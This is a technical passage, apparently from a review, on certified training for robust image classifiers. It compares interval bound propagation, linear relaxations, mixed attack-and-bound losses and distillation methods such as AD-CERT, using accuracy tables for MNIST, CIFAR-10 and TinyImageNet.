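Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the speed of interval bounds with the tightness of a linear relaxation. Their method, CROWN-IBP, computes l and u for all the hidden units in one IBP forward pass. It then makes one CROWN backward pass from the margin to the input, much like the pass in Wong and Kolter's method. This avoids the slow step of computing a tight bound for every hidden unit.

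In the small network, the forward pass gives the range −0.2 to 0.6 for the input to h2, and the backward pass then gives a margin of at least 0.1, as before. The training loss uses a weighted average of this bound and the IBP bound. With equal weights, the average is −0.05. Any such average is also a valid lower bound, because it can't exceed the larger of two valid lower bounds. Early in training, when the intervals are loosest, most of the weight is on the CROWN bound. The weight shifts towards the IBP bound as the network adapts.

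On MNIST, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from 91.5% with IBP to 93.0% at ε = 0.3, and from 85.0% to 87.9% at ε = 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it reached 33.1% at ε = 8/255. At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 44.1% to 54.0%, but the 44.1% matches what Gowal and colleagues certified with intervals alone. Gowal and colleagues certified 50.0% with an exact solver, so the improvement from training is probably closer to four points.

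### The puzzle of tight relaxations

The final move back to IBP is surprising because a tighter relaxation estimates the worst-case loss more accurately, so one would expect it to train better networks. Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations, using each for both training and certification. They measured tightness on a fixed, ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Wong and Kolter's relaxation appears under their name, and hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but treats everything else exactly. CROWN-IBP here keeps the CROWN bound throughout training.

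| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

IBP is the loosest of the five and gives the best result on both tasks. It did best on five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested, and CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead on the other.

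Zhang and colleagues suggested that linear relaxations regularise the network too strongly. When they trained with a version of Wong and Kolter's method and raised ε, the weights in one layer grew until ε reached about 0.2, then began to shrink, and the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing.

Jovanović and colleagues instead blame the optimisation. They point out that hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it can certify anything IBP can. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. It did worse, so they conclude that gradient descent must be finding worse weights. They identify two properties that could cause this.

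The first is continuity. Consider a unit that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x and the weight w both lie between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN uses one of two lower lines for an unstable ReLU, depending on whether the positive or the negative part of its input range is larger. Its bound is 1 when w is zero or negative, but equals w when w is positive. At w = 0.1 the bound is only 0.1. Lowering w to zero would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient points towards a larger w because it does not reflect the jump at zero.

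The second is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a line. In the other relaxations, the slope u/(u − l) also depends on the weights, and each layer multiplies such ratios together. In the worst case, the bound for a network with three linear layers of 100 units each is a ratio of polynomials of degree 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

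The table fits this account, since every relaxation except IBP has at least one of the two defects. But five relaxations are too few to separate the causes, and they differ in other ways. A more controlled experiment started from IBP and widened the intervals before each ReLU. Moderate widening without jumps gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. When the widening jumped as the weights changed, with tightness kept similar, certified accuracy was 81.8% if the jumps were rare and 57.0% if they were very frequent. Much more widening without jumps reduced it to 13.4%. So both tightness and continuity matter, but a few jumps do little harm.

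Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the other relaxations, but none of the repaired versions did better than IBP. Removing CROWN's jumps, for example, made it much looser.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should allow tight relaxations to train better networks. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. During training, they replace the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights, using Gaussian noise. Randomised smoothing instead adds noise to the input at prediction time. They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and that its local optima are less sharp.

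The average cannot be computed exactly, so the first method, PGPE, estimates it by sampling. It draws 128 random changes to the weights, tries adding and subtracting each one, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It does not need the gradient of the relaxation. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network, measured with the same branch-and-bound verifier throughout.

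| Task | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP is ahead on all four tasks. With smoothing, CROWN is ahead on all four, but only barely at the larger radii. This supports the explanation, but part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse with smoothing. PGPE explores only 128 directions among all the network's weights, so it is a poor optimiser for a loss that was already smooth. Ordinary IBP training still gives the best result at the larger radii.

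A second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster. It has a weaker theoretical basis, because averaged gradients don't fully account for jumps. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a deeper network with 281,000 parameters reached 45.4% certified accuracy with IBP training, 53.2% with CROWN and 54.9% with CROWN and RGS. CROWN was well ahead of IBP even without smoothing, so the puzzle doesn't arise for every network at small radii.

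IBP also needs less computation than CROWN. A network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3% on the same task when trained with CROWN and RGS, while IBP reached 56.0% with 17.2 million parameters. But CROWN needs too much computation to train the larger network, which reached 63.2% with a loss that combines IBP with attacks. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle may have other causes. Kaulen and colleagues report that methods based on IBP still give the best results in 2026.

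### What intervals can and cannot prove

One theoretical result suggests that intervals may not have a limit that no training method can overcome. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this kind of result to the finite-precision arithmetic that computers use. These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training can find them or that they are small enough to use.

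*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves two limits. One concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with alternating labels. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify every input correctly up to the midpoints between them. But for any ReLU network, whatever its shape, interval arithmetic fails to prove this for at least one smaller ball inside those regions.

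The second limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points on a line are 2 apart, have alternating labels, and each need a proof within radius α. Interval analysis cannot provide all these proofs for any one-hidden-layer network if there are 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. The alternating labels require the network's output to rise and fall repeatedly. A single hidden layer can do this only by subtracting ReLUs from one another, as h1 − h2 does in the small network, and interval analysis doesn't account for the cancellation. The lost precision builds up towards the ends of the line.

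Mirman and colleagues present these results as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it requires proofs up to the midpoints. If the balls leave any gap between them, Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that some deeper network can be proved robust on all of them. Image benchmarks require proofs only within a fixed ε, so whether the three-point theorem applies depends on how close images of different classes are. The one-layer limit holds even when there are gaps, but image classifiers have more than one hidden layer.

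## Why do the best certified training methods also use attacks?

A network trained only on interval bounds is easy to verify but misclassifies many clean images. On CIFAR-10, a well-tuned IBP network has 67.5% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 2/255 and 48.5% at 8/255. The teacher network used by Melis and colleagues, which has the same architecture but is trained against PGD at 2/255, has 88.7% clean accuracy.

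Much of this loss occurs because the IBP bound is loose. It includes combinations of hidden values that no single input can produce, and training on this bound penalises them as heavily as real ones. The network can reduce the penalty by keeping its intervals narrow in every layer, which mostly means small weights and little cancellation between units. That leaves it less freedom to separate the classes.

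Training on attacks alone avoids this problem but produces networks that verifiers can't certify. The best recent methods therefore train on a loss between the attack loss and the IBP loss.

### Three ways to combine attacks and intervals

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals over a small box instead of the whole perturbation set:

1. Run PGD to find a damaging point in the ball of radius ε.
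2. Place a box of radius λε around that point, with λ between 0 and 1, and shift it if necessary so that it stays inside the ball.
3. Pass the box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

In the small network from the previous section, with ε = 0.2, PGD starting from (0.6, 0.4) lowers x2 and stops at (0.6, 0.2), where the margin is 0.2. With λ = 0.25, the box has a radius of 0.05 and its centre shifts to (0.6, 0.25). Then h1 lies between 0.75 and 0.95, and h2 between 0.25 and 0.45, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.1. This is much closer to the true minimum than the −0.2 that IBP gives for the full ball.

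TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the network into earlier and later layers. IBP carries the full ball through the earlier layers and produces a box of possible values at the split. PGD then searches that box for the values that produce the worst output from the later layers. Intervals overestimate the worst case and attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, which adds a lot of computation. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball.

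MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

In the small network, the attack loss is 0.60 and the IBP loss is 0.80, so α = 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.70. The closely related CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss. The attack margin is 0.2 and the IBP margin is −0.2, so their average is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

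The best value of α can be very small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP settings Kaulen and colleagues list from their search have α between 0.001 and 0.002, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. Even a tiny weight can matter, because intervals in a deep network can be extremely wide, which makes the IBP loss large. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 200, the IBP term contributes 0.4 at α = 0.002, almost half of the total.

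### Expressive losses

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives a formal definition of what several of these losses have in common. A loss with a parameter α is expressive if it meets three conditions:

- It equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the upper bound, here the IBP loss, at α = 1.
- It stays between those two values for every α in between.
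- It rises continuously as α increases.

MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are expressive, and so is SABR if the size of its box is treated as α. A box of size zero contains only the attack point, and a full-size box covers the whole ball. An expressive loss therefore lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up for provable robustness.

The best choice of α usually lies between the two extremes. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.05 and 0.0005 in a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but then fell sharply when the network became too hard to verify.

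A small α works only with a strong verifier. For the MTL-IBP network published for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, quick verifiers without branching certified 51.4% of the images, while branch and bound certified 63.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%. At the smaller radius, branch and bound can certify many images that the quick verifiers can't, so training doesn't have to make the network provable by intervals alone.

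### The loss depends on an attack, but the certificate doesn't

These mixed losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. Suppose PGD fails on the small network and stays at (0.6, 0.4). The lowest margin in SABR's box around that point is 0.4, but the margin falls to 0.2 elsewhere in the ball. On another network, the same error could cause SABR to miss a misclassification. Some training runs also use a larger ball for the attack than for certification, to put more weight on the attack. Then even the attack loss may not be a valid lower bound.

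The verifier uses only the final weights, the image and the perturbation set, so the proof doesn't depend on the training loss. A weak attack during training can make the network less robust or harder to verify, which lowers certified accuracy. But, as with SmoothAdv, it can't invalidate a certificate, because a sound verifier never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the set.

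Melis and colleagues check each test image as follows:

1. Classify the clean image. If the answer is wrong, the image counts as uncertified.
2. Run AutoAttack. If it finds a misclassified input, the image counts as uncertified.
3. Try IBP, then CROWN, then a more precise version called α-CROWN, and stop at the first proof.
4. If all three fail, run branch and bound for up to 400 seconds. If there is still no proof, the image counts as uncertified.

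AutoAttack only saves time here, because an image that survives it still needs a proof.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) is trained to match some of the outputs or internal values of an existing one (the teacher). The teachers are adversarially trained, because such networks have better clean and empirical robust accuracy than certified ones. In both methods, the student has the same architecture as its teacher, and its loss includes IBP bounds to keep the student verifiable.

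De Palma's CC-DIST, from February 2026, trains the student to match the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. For each feature, the method mixes the student's value on the attacked image with each of the student's two IBP bounds, lower and upper, which gives an interval. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of that interval. For example, suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the student's IBP bounds are 0 and 2.4. If the bounds have a weight of α = 0.1, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.96, so the penalty is 0.28², or about 0.08. CC-DIST adds the sum of these penalties, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the CC-IBP loss.

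The table gives averages over six training runs. The last task uses ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Task | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-DIST | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

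The teacher helps clean accuracy more than certified accuracy. At 8/255 the gain in certified accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. On the downscaled ImageNet images, both methods certify more than twice the 6.1% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018. De Palma also tried teachers trained without attacks and got worse results, so the student benefits from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

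AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, makes the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead:

loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ) + α · IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The teacher receives the clean image, and the student receives a version that PGD has perturbed to make the student misclassify it. The formula is the same as MTL-IBP's except that the KL term replaces the attack loss.

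The replacement gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to the correct class and 10% to the only other class, the KL term is smallest when the student's logit margin under attack is log 9, or about 2.2. The ordinary attack loss has no such minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP. AD-CERT isn't strictly expressive, because at α = 0 it gives the KL term instead of the attack loss.

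### Certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes

Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with earlier methods. Most of the figures for the earlier methods come from CTBench, a library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev released in 2025. They reimplemented the main certified training methods, tuned each one systematically, and mostly got higher certified accuracy than the original papers reported. All the networks in the comparison except SortNet are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks.

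| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
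| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 25.69% | 18.18% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about nine points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy is almost twelve points higher. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is only about half a point higher. On MNIST, the methods have similar certified accuracy, ranging from 98.1% to 98.5% at ε = 0.1 and from 93.4% to 94.0% at ε = 0.3.

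SortNet, whose architecture limits its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant to 1, has the best result at 8/255. It certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT and has higher clean accuracy, but it is far behind at the smaller radii. De Palma takes SortNet's lead as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at large radii. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% with randomised smoothing, which is higher than any figure in the table, but that guarantee is only probabilistic.

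AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by only 0.48 points at 2/255 and by about 0.3 on the other two tasks. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, because retraining with a different random seed can change a result by about that much.

Melis and colleagues also trained both methods in their own setup, where AD-CERT reached 65.2% at 2/255 and CC-DIST 59.8%, a much larger gap. But De Palma's six CC-DIST runs averaged 64.4%, so most of that gap probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could improve CC-DIST. At 8/255, they trained each method with three random seeds, and AD-CERT averaged 35.8%, MTL-IBP 35.1% and CC-DIST 34.7%.

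### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each row of the table gives one network per task, but every method can produce many, with different balances of clean and certified accuracy. CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone, other researchers tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, and many didn't report what they tuned for. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's whole trade-off curve, or Pareto front. A network belongs on the curve if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

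They ran an automated search over all the important training settings, with 300 training runs for each method and task. They used quick verifiers during the search, then checked a selection of the best networks with branch and bound. The table compares some of these networks with the CTBench results.

| Task | Method | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
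| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
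| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

These results change the estimate of how much attacks contribute. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CTBench version of CROWN-IBP, which uses no attack in training, was 7.3 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and 11.2 points behind in clean accuracy. After retuning, it was about 3.5 points behind on both, so at least half of the apparent benefit of attacks came from poor tuning of the older method. One reason for the poor tuning is that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss. The search found better networks when the clean loss had more weight, often for longer. On TinyImageNet, however, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy grew from 5.6 to 8.5 points after retuning.

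At 8/255, the combined curve includes networks from IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. IBP and CROWN-IBP, which don't use attacks, are best at higher clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP are best at higher certified accuracy, but the differences are small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The best certified accuracy for a ReLU network at 8/255 has risen from 32.0%, reported by Gowal and colleagues in 2018, to 35.8% with AD-CERT. At 2/255, the figure for IBP-based training rose from 50.0% to 65.1% over the same period.

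Retuning also weakens the evidence that AD-CERT gives the best results. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same clean accuracy. But Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT only a little, so a similar search might improve it too.

Most of these figures are probably too high for new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison, to match earlier work. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings and the test set only for the final measurement. The new curves were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. They don't say whether they retrained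 the final networks on all the training images, so part of the drop may come from having less training data. The certificates for individual test images remain valid even when the settings were chosen on the test set.

### The cost of verification

Relying on branch and bound makes verification slow. The table shows how many hours Kaulen and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10, using one H100 GPU at a time and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each total covers all the networks they verified for one method's curve, which is 10 or 11 networks at 2/255 and 8 to 13 at 8/255.

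| Method | Seconds per image, 2/255 | Total hours, 2/255 | Seconds per image, 8/255 | Total hours, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 226 | 13.7 | 494 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 752 | 9.1 | 202 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 1,590 | 15.5 | 518 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 1,315 | 11.7 | 391 |

Verifying one MTL-IBP network on the 10,000 test images at 2/255 takes about 130 hours, compared with about 20 hours for an IBP network. The methods that use attacks have their largest advantage over IBP on CIFAR-10 at this radius, but quick verifiers fail more often on the networks they train. AD-CERT shows a similar pattern on different hardware. Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train the network and 73 hours to verify it at 2/255, compared with about 4 hours to train and 10 hours to verify at 8/255.

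The verifier spends much of this time on images it never certifies. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours and the total for SABR from 1,585 to 227. Certified accuracy fell slightly, but mostly the same networks remained on the curves. They recommend designing training methods that make networks quick to verify, instead of raising the time limit further to certify a few more images.

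## How do the two families compare when measured side by side?

The usual benchmark for both families is CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the best adversarially trained networks classify about three quarters of the test images correctly. The highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is about 40%. The training methods account for part of this gap, but much of it comes from differences in network size and training data.

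### The best network from each family

RobustBench ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on this task, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it still held that rank in June 2026. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers that are 16 times as wide as in the basic design. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher accuracy for ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer trained with TRADES. The table compares these two networks with SortNet and two networks from Melis and colleagues.

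| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 | TRADES, generated images added | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial, 300 million generated images added | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Seven-layer CNN | PGD | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| SortNet | Lipschitz constraint | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| Seven-layer CNN | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

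AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even at the top of the leaderboard. The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, adds a processing step to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%. An attack adapted to this step lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound, so subtracting SortNet's certified accuracy from the WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy can exaggerate the gap between them. But SortNet's true robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 54.84%, and a new attack would have to lower the WideResNet's robust accuracy by another 19 points to reach that level. New attacks have usually taken only a few points off networks trained against multi-step PGD, so the WideResNet is very probably more robust, although nobody has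 proved it.

These networks were trained with very different amounts of data and compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs, at 3.18 steps per second and 1,024 images per step. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, that took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT's network, which has only seven layers, on CIFAR-10's own training images.

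The same seven-layer architecture has 41.99% AutoAttack accuracy after PGD training. The WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy is 38 points higher than AD-CERT's certified accuracy, but about 32 of those points are the gap between the large and small adversarially trained networks, and only about six are the gap between the two small networks.

Certified training can't easily close the gap by using larger networks, because intervals widen with depth. De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss of untrained networks at a radius of 24/255 averaged about 11,000 for a five-layer network, 870,000 for a seven-layer one and 2 × 10¹⁶ for a PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized residual network. They couldn't apply pure IBP training to the PreActResNet-18 with the short schedule common in adversarial training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports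 46.95% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the same type of network with ten-step PGD training.

### The same architecture with and without a certificate

AD-CERT's student and its adversarially trained teacher share an architecture, which makes them a fairer comparison. Melis and colleagues measured both on five tasks.

| Task | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: clean | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
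|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy but only about five points of AutoAttack accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 35.84% and its AutoAttack accuracy of 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the certified figure. The network fails on the other uncertified images, misclassifying 46.3% of the test images without any attack and another 17.0% under AutoAttack.

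AutoAttack changes the answer on 32% of the images that the student classifies correctly, compared with 43% for the teacher, so the student is less fragile by this measure. Its low certified accuracy therefore comes mainly from ordinary classification errors.

At 2/255, the verifier leaves more images undecided, and certified accuracy is 3.3 points below AutoAttack accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy, so the student is more robust than its teacher on this test set, and no future attack can change that.

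Another experiment suggests that the IBP term causes the lost accuracy. When Melis and colleagues removed that term at 2/255 and trained the student by distillation alone, the student had 88.64% clean and 73.62% AutoAttack accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 0.03 points below the teacher's, and its AutoAttack accuracy was at least as high as the teacher's. With the IBP term, the student's clean accuracy was about nine points lower than without it, and its AutoAttack accuracy was about five points lower.

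The teacher's certified accuracy of "about 0%" is a rough estimate. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues tested no others. Even if it could certify 10% of all images, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about a third of the time.

### A comparison across datasets and norms

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with four certified methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The certified methods were Wong and Kolter's, IBP, CROWN-IBP and FAST-IBP, a version of IBP that needs less computation. They used one basic architecture per dataset. They ran AutoAttack on every network, so the comparison covers empirical robustness for both families and ignores the value of a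 proof.

The table converts their CIFAR-10 error rates into AutoAttack accuracies.

| Perturbation set | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter | IBP | FAST-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 47.4% | 52.4% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 10.0% |

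Adversarial training leads in every row except ℓ∞ at 8/255, and even there its clean accuracy is 76.1%, compared with about 46% for FAST-IBP. On TinyImageNet, the best certified method trails adversarial training by up to 35 points in clean accuracy and up to 20 points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

On MNIST, FAST-IBP instead had the best AutoAttack accuracy against ℓ∞ changes at all four radii. At radius 0.4, it reached 89.6%, compared with 67.9% for adversarial training. Against ℓ2 changes on MNIST, adversarial training again did better.

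The ℓ2 rows also show the reverse of the puzzle of tight relaxations, because Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the tightest tested, gives the best certified network, while FAST-IBP at 72/255 does no better than guessing. A likely reason is that intervals replace the ℓ2 ball with the smallest box around it, whose corners are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a network trained on intervals has to resist many changes far outside the ball.

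De Bartolomeis and colleagues followed each method's published training settings, so the schedules differ widely. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training ran for 150 epochs, Wong and Kolter's method for 60, and IBP and CROWN-IBP for 2,000. The comparison also leaves out methods that combine attacks with interval bounds, such as SABR and TAPS.

### Proposed causes of the gap

De Bartolomeis and colleagues link the gap to the perturbation radius, the distance between classes, and how directly the perturbation set points at the decision boundary. They tested these factors on artificial data in which the two classes are concentric spheres in ten dimensions, so they could set the distance between classes freely as the difference between the spheres' radii. For certified training, they used Wong and Kolter's method on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

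Increasing the ℓ2 radius steadily widened the gap between the methods. Moving the spheres closer together did too, producing gaps of up to 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 points in robust accuracy.

The researchers varied the direction of the changes but not their size by allowing an attacker to move only along k random perpendicular lines. With more lines, one is more likely to point roughly towards the boundary. Increasing k widened the gap to as much as 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gaps reached 15 and 5 points, respectively.

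Their explanation is that all three factors create more unstable ReLUs, the units for which a relaxation allows impossible outputs. When classes are close together relative to the radius, the boundary between them must bend more, so a ReLU network needs more linear pieces to represent it. More units then switch on or off within the perturbation set of a training point.

In the small network with two inputs, the radius matters even when only one ReLU is unstable. If ε rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the true minimum margin falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the network is still robust. Wong and Kolter's bound falls from 0.1 to −0.05, and training on that bound penalises the network as if it had made an error. Adversarial training doesn't penalise the network in this way, because an attack evaluates only real inputs.

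The number of unstable units rose with each factor, both on the spheres and in the CIFAR-10 experiments. This evidence is only correlational, since De Bartolomeis and colleagues found no way to change the number of unstable units while keeping everything else the same.

### IBP at large radii

De Palma and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 in which certified training does better. They trained the seven-layer network for 160 epochs with either pure IBP or ten-step PGD, and averaged five runs of each. The certified figures come from interval bounds alone.

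| Task | IBP: clean | IBP: AutoAttack | IBP: certified | PGD: clean | PGD: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 39.37% | 29.43% | 29.02% | 77.07% | 40.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.65% | 21.72% | 21.62% | 58.44% | 21.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 23.51% | 16.73% | 16.56% | 39.99% | 15.14% |
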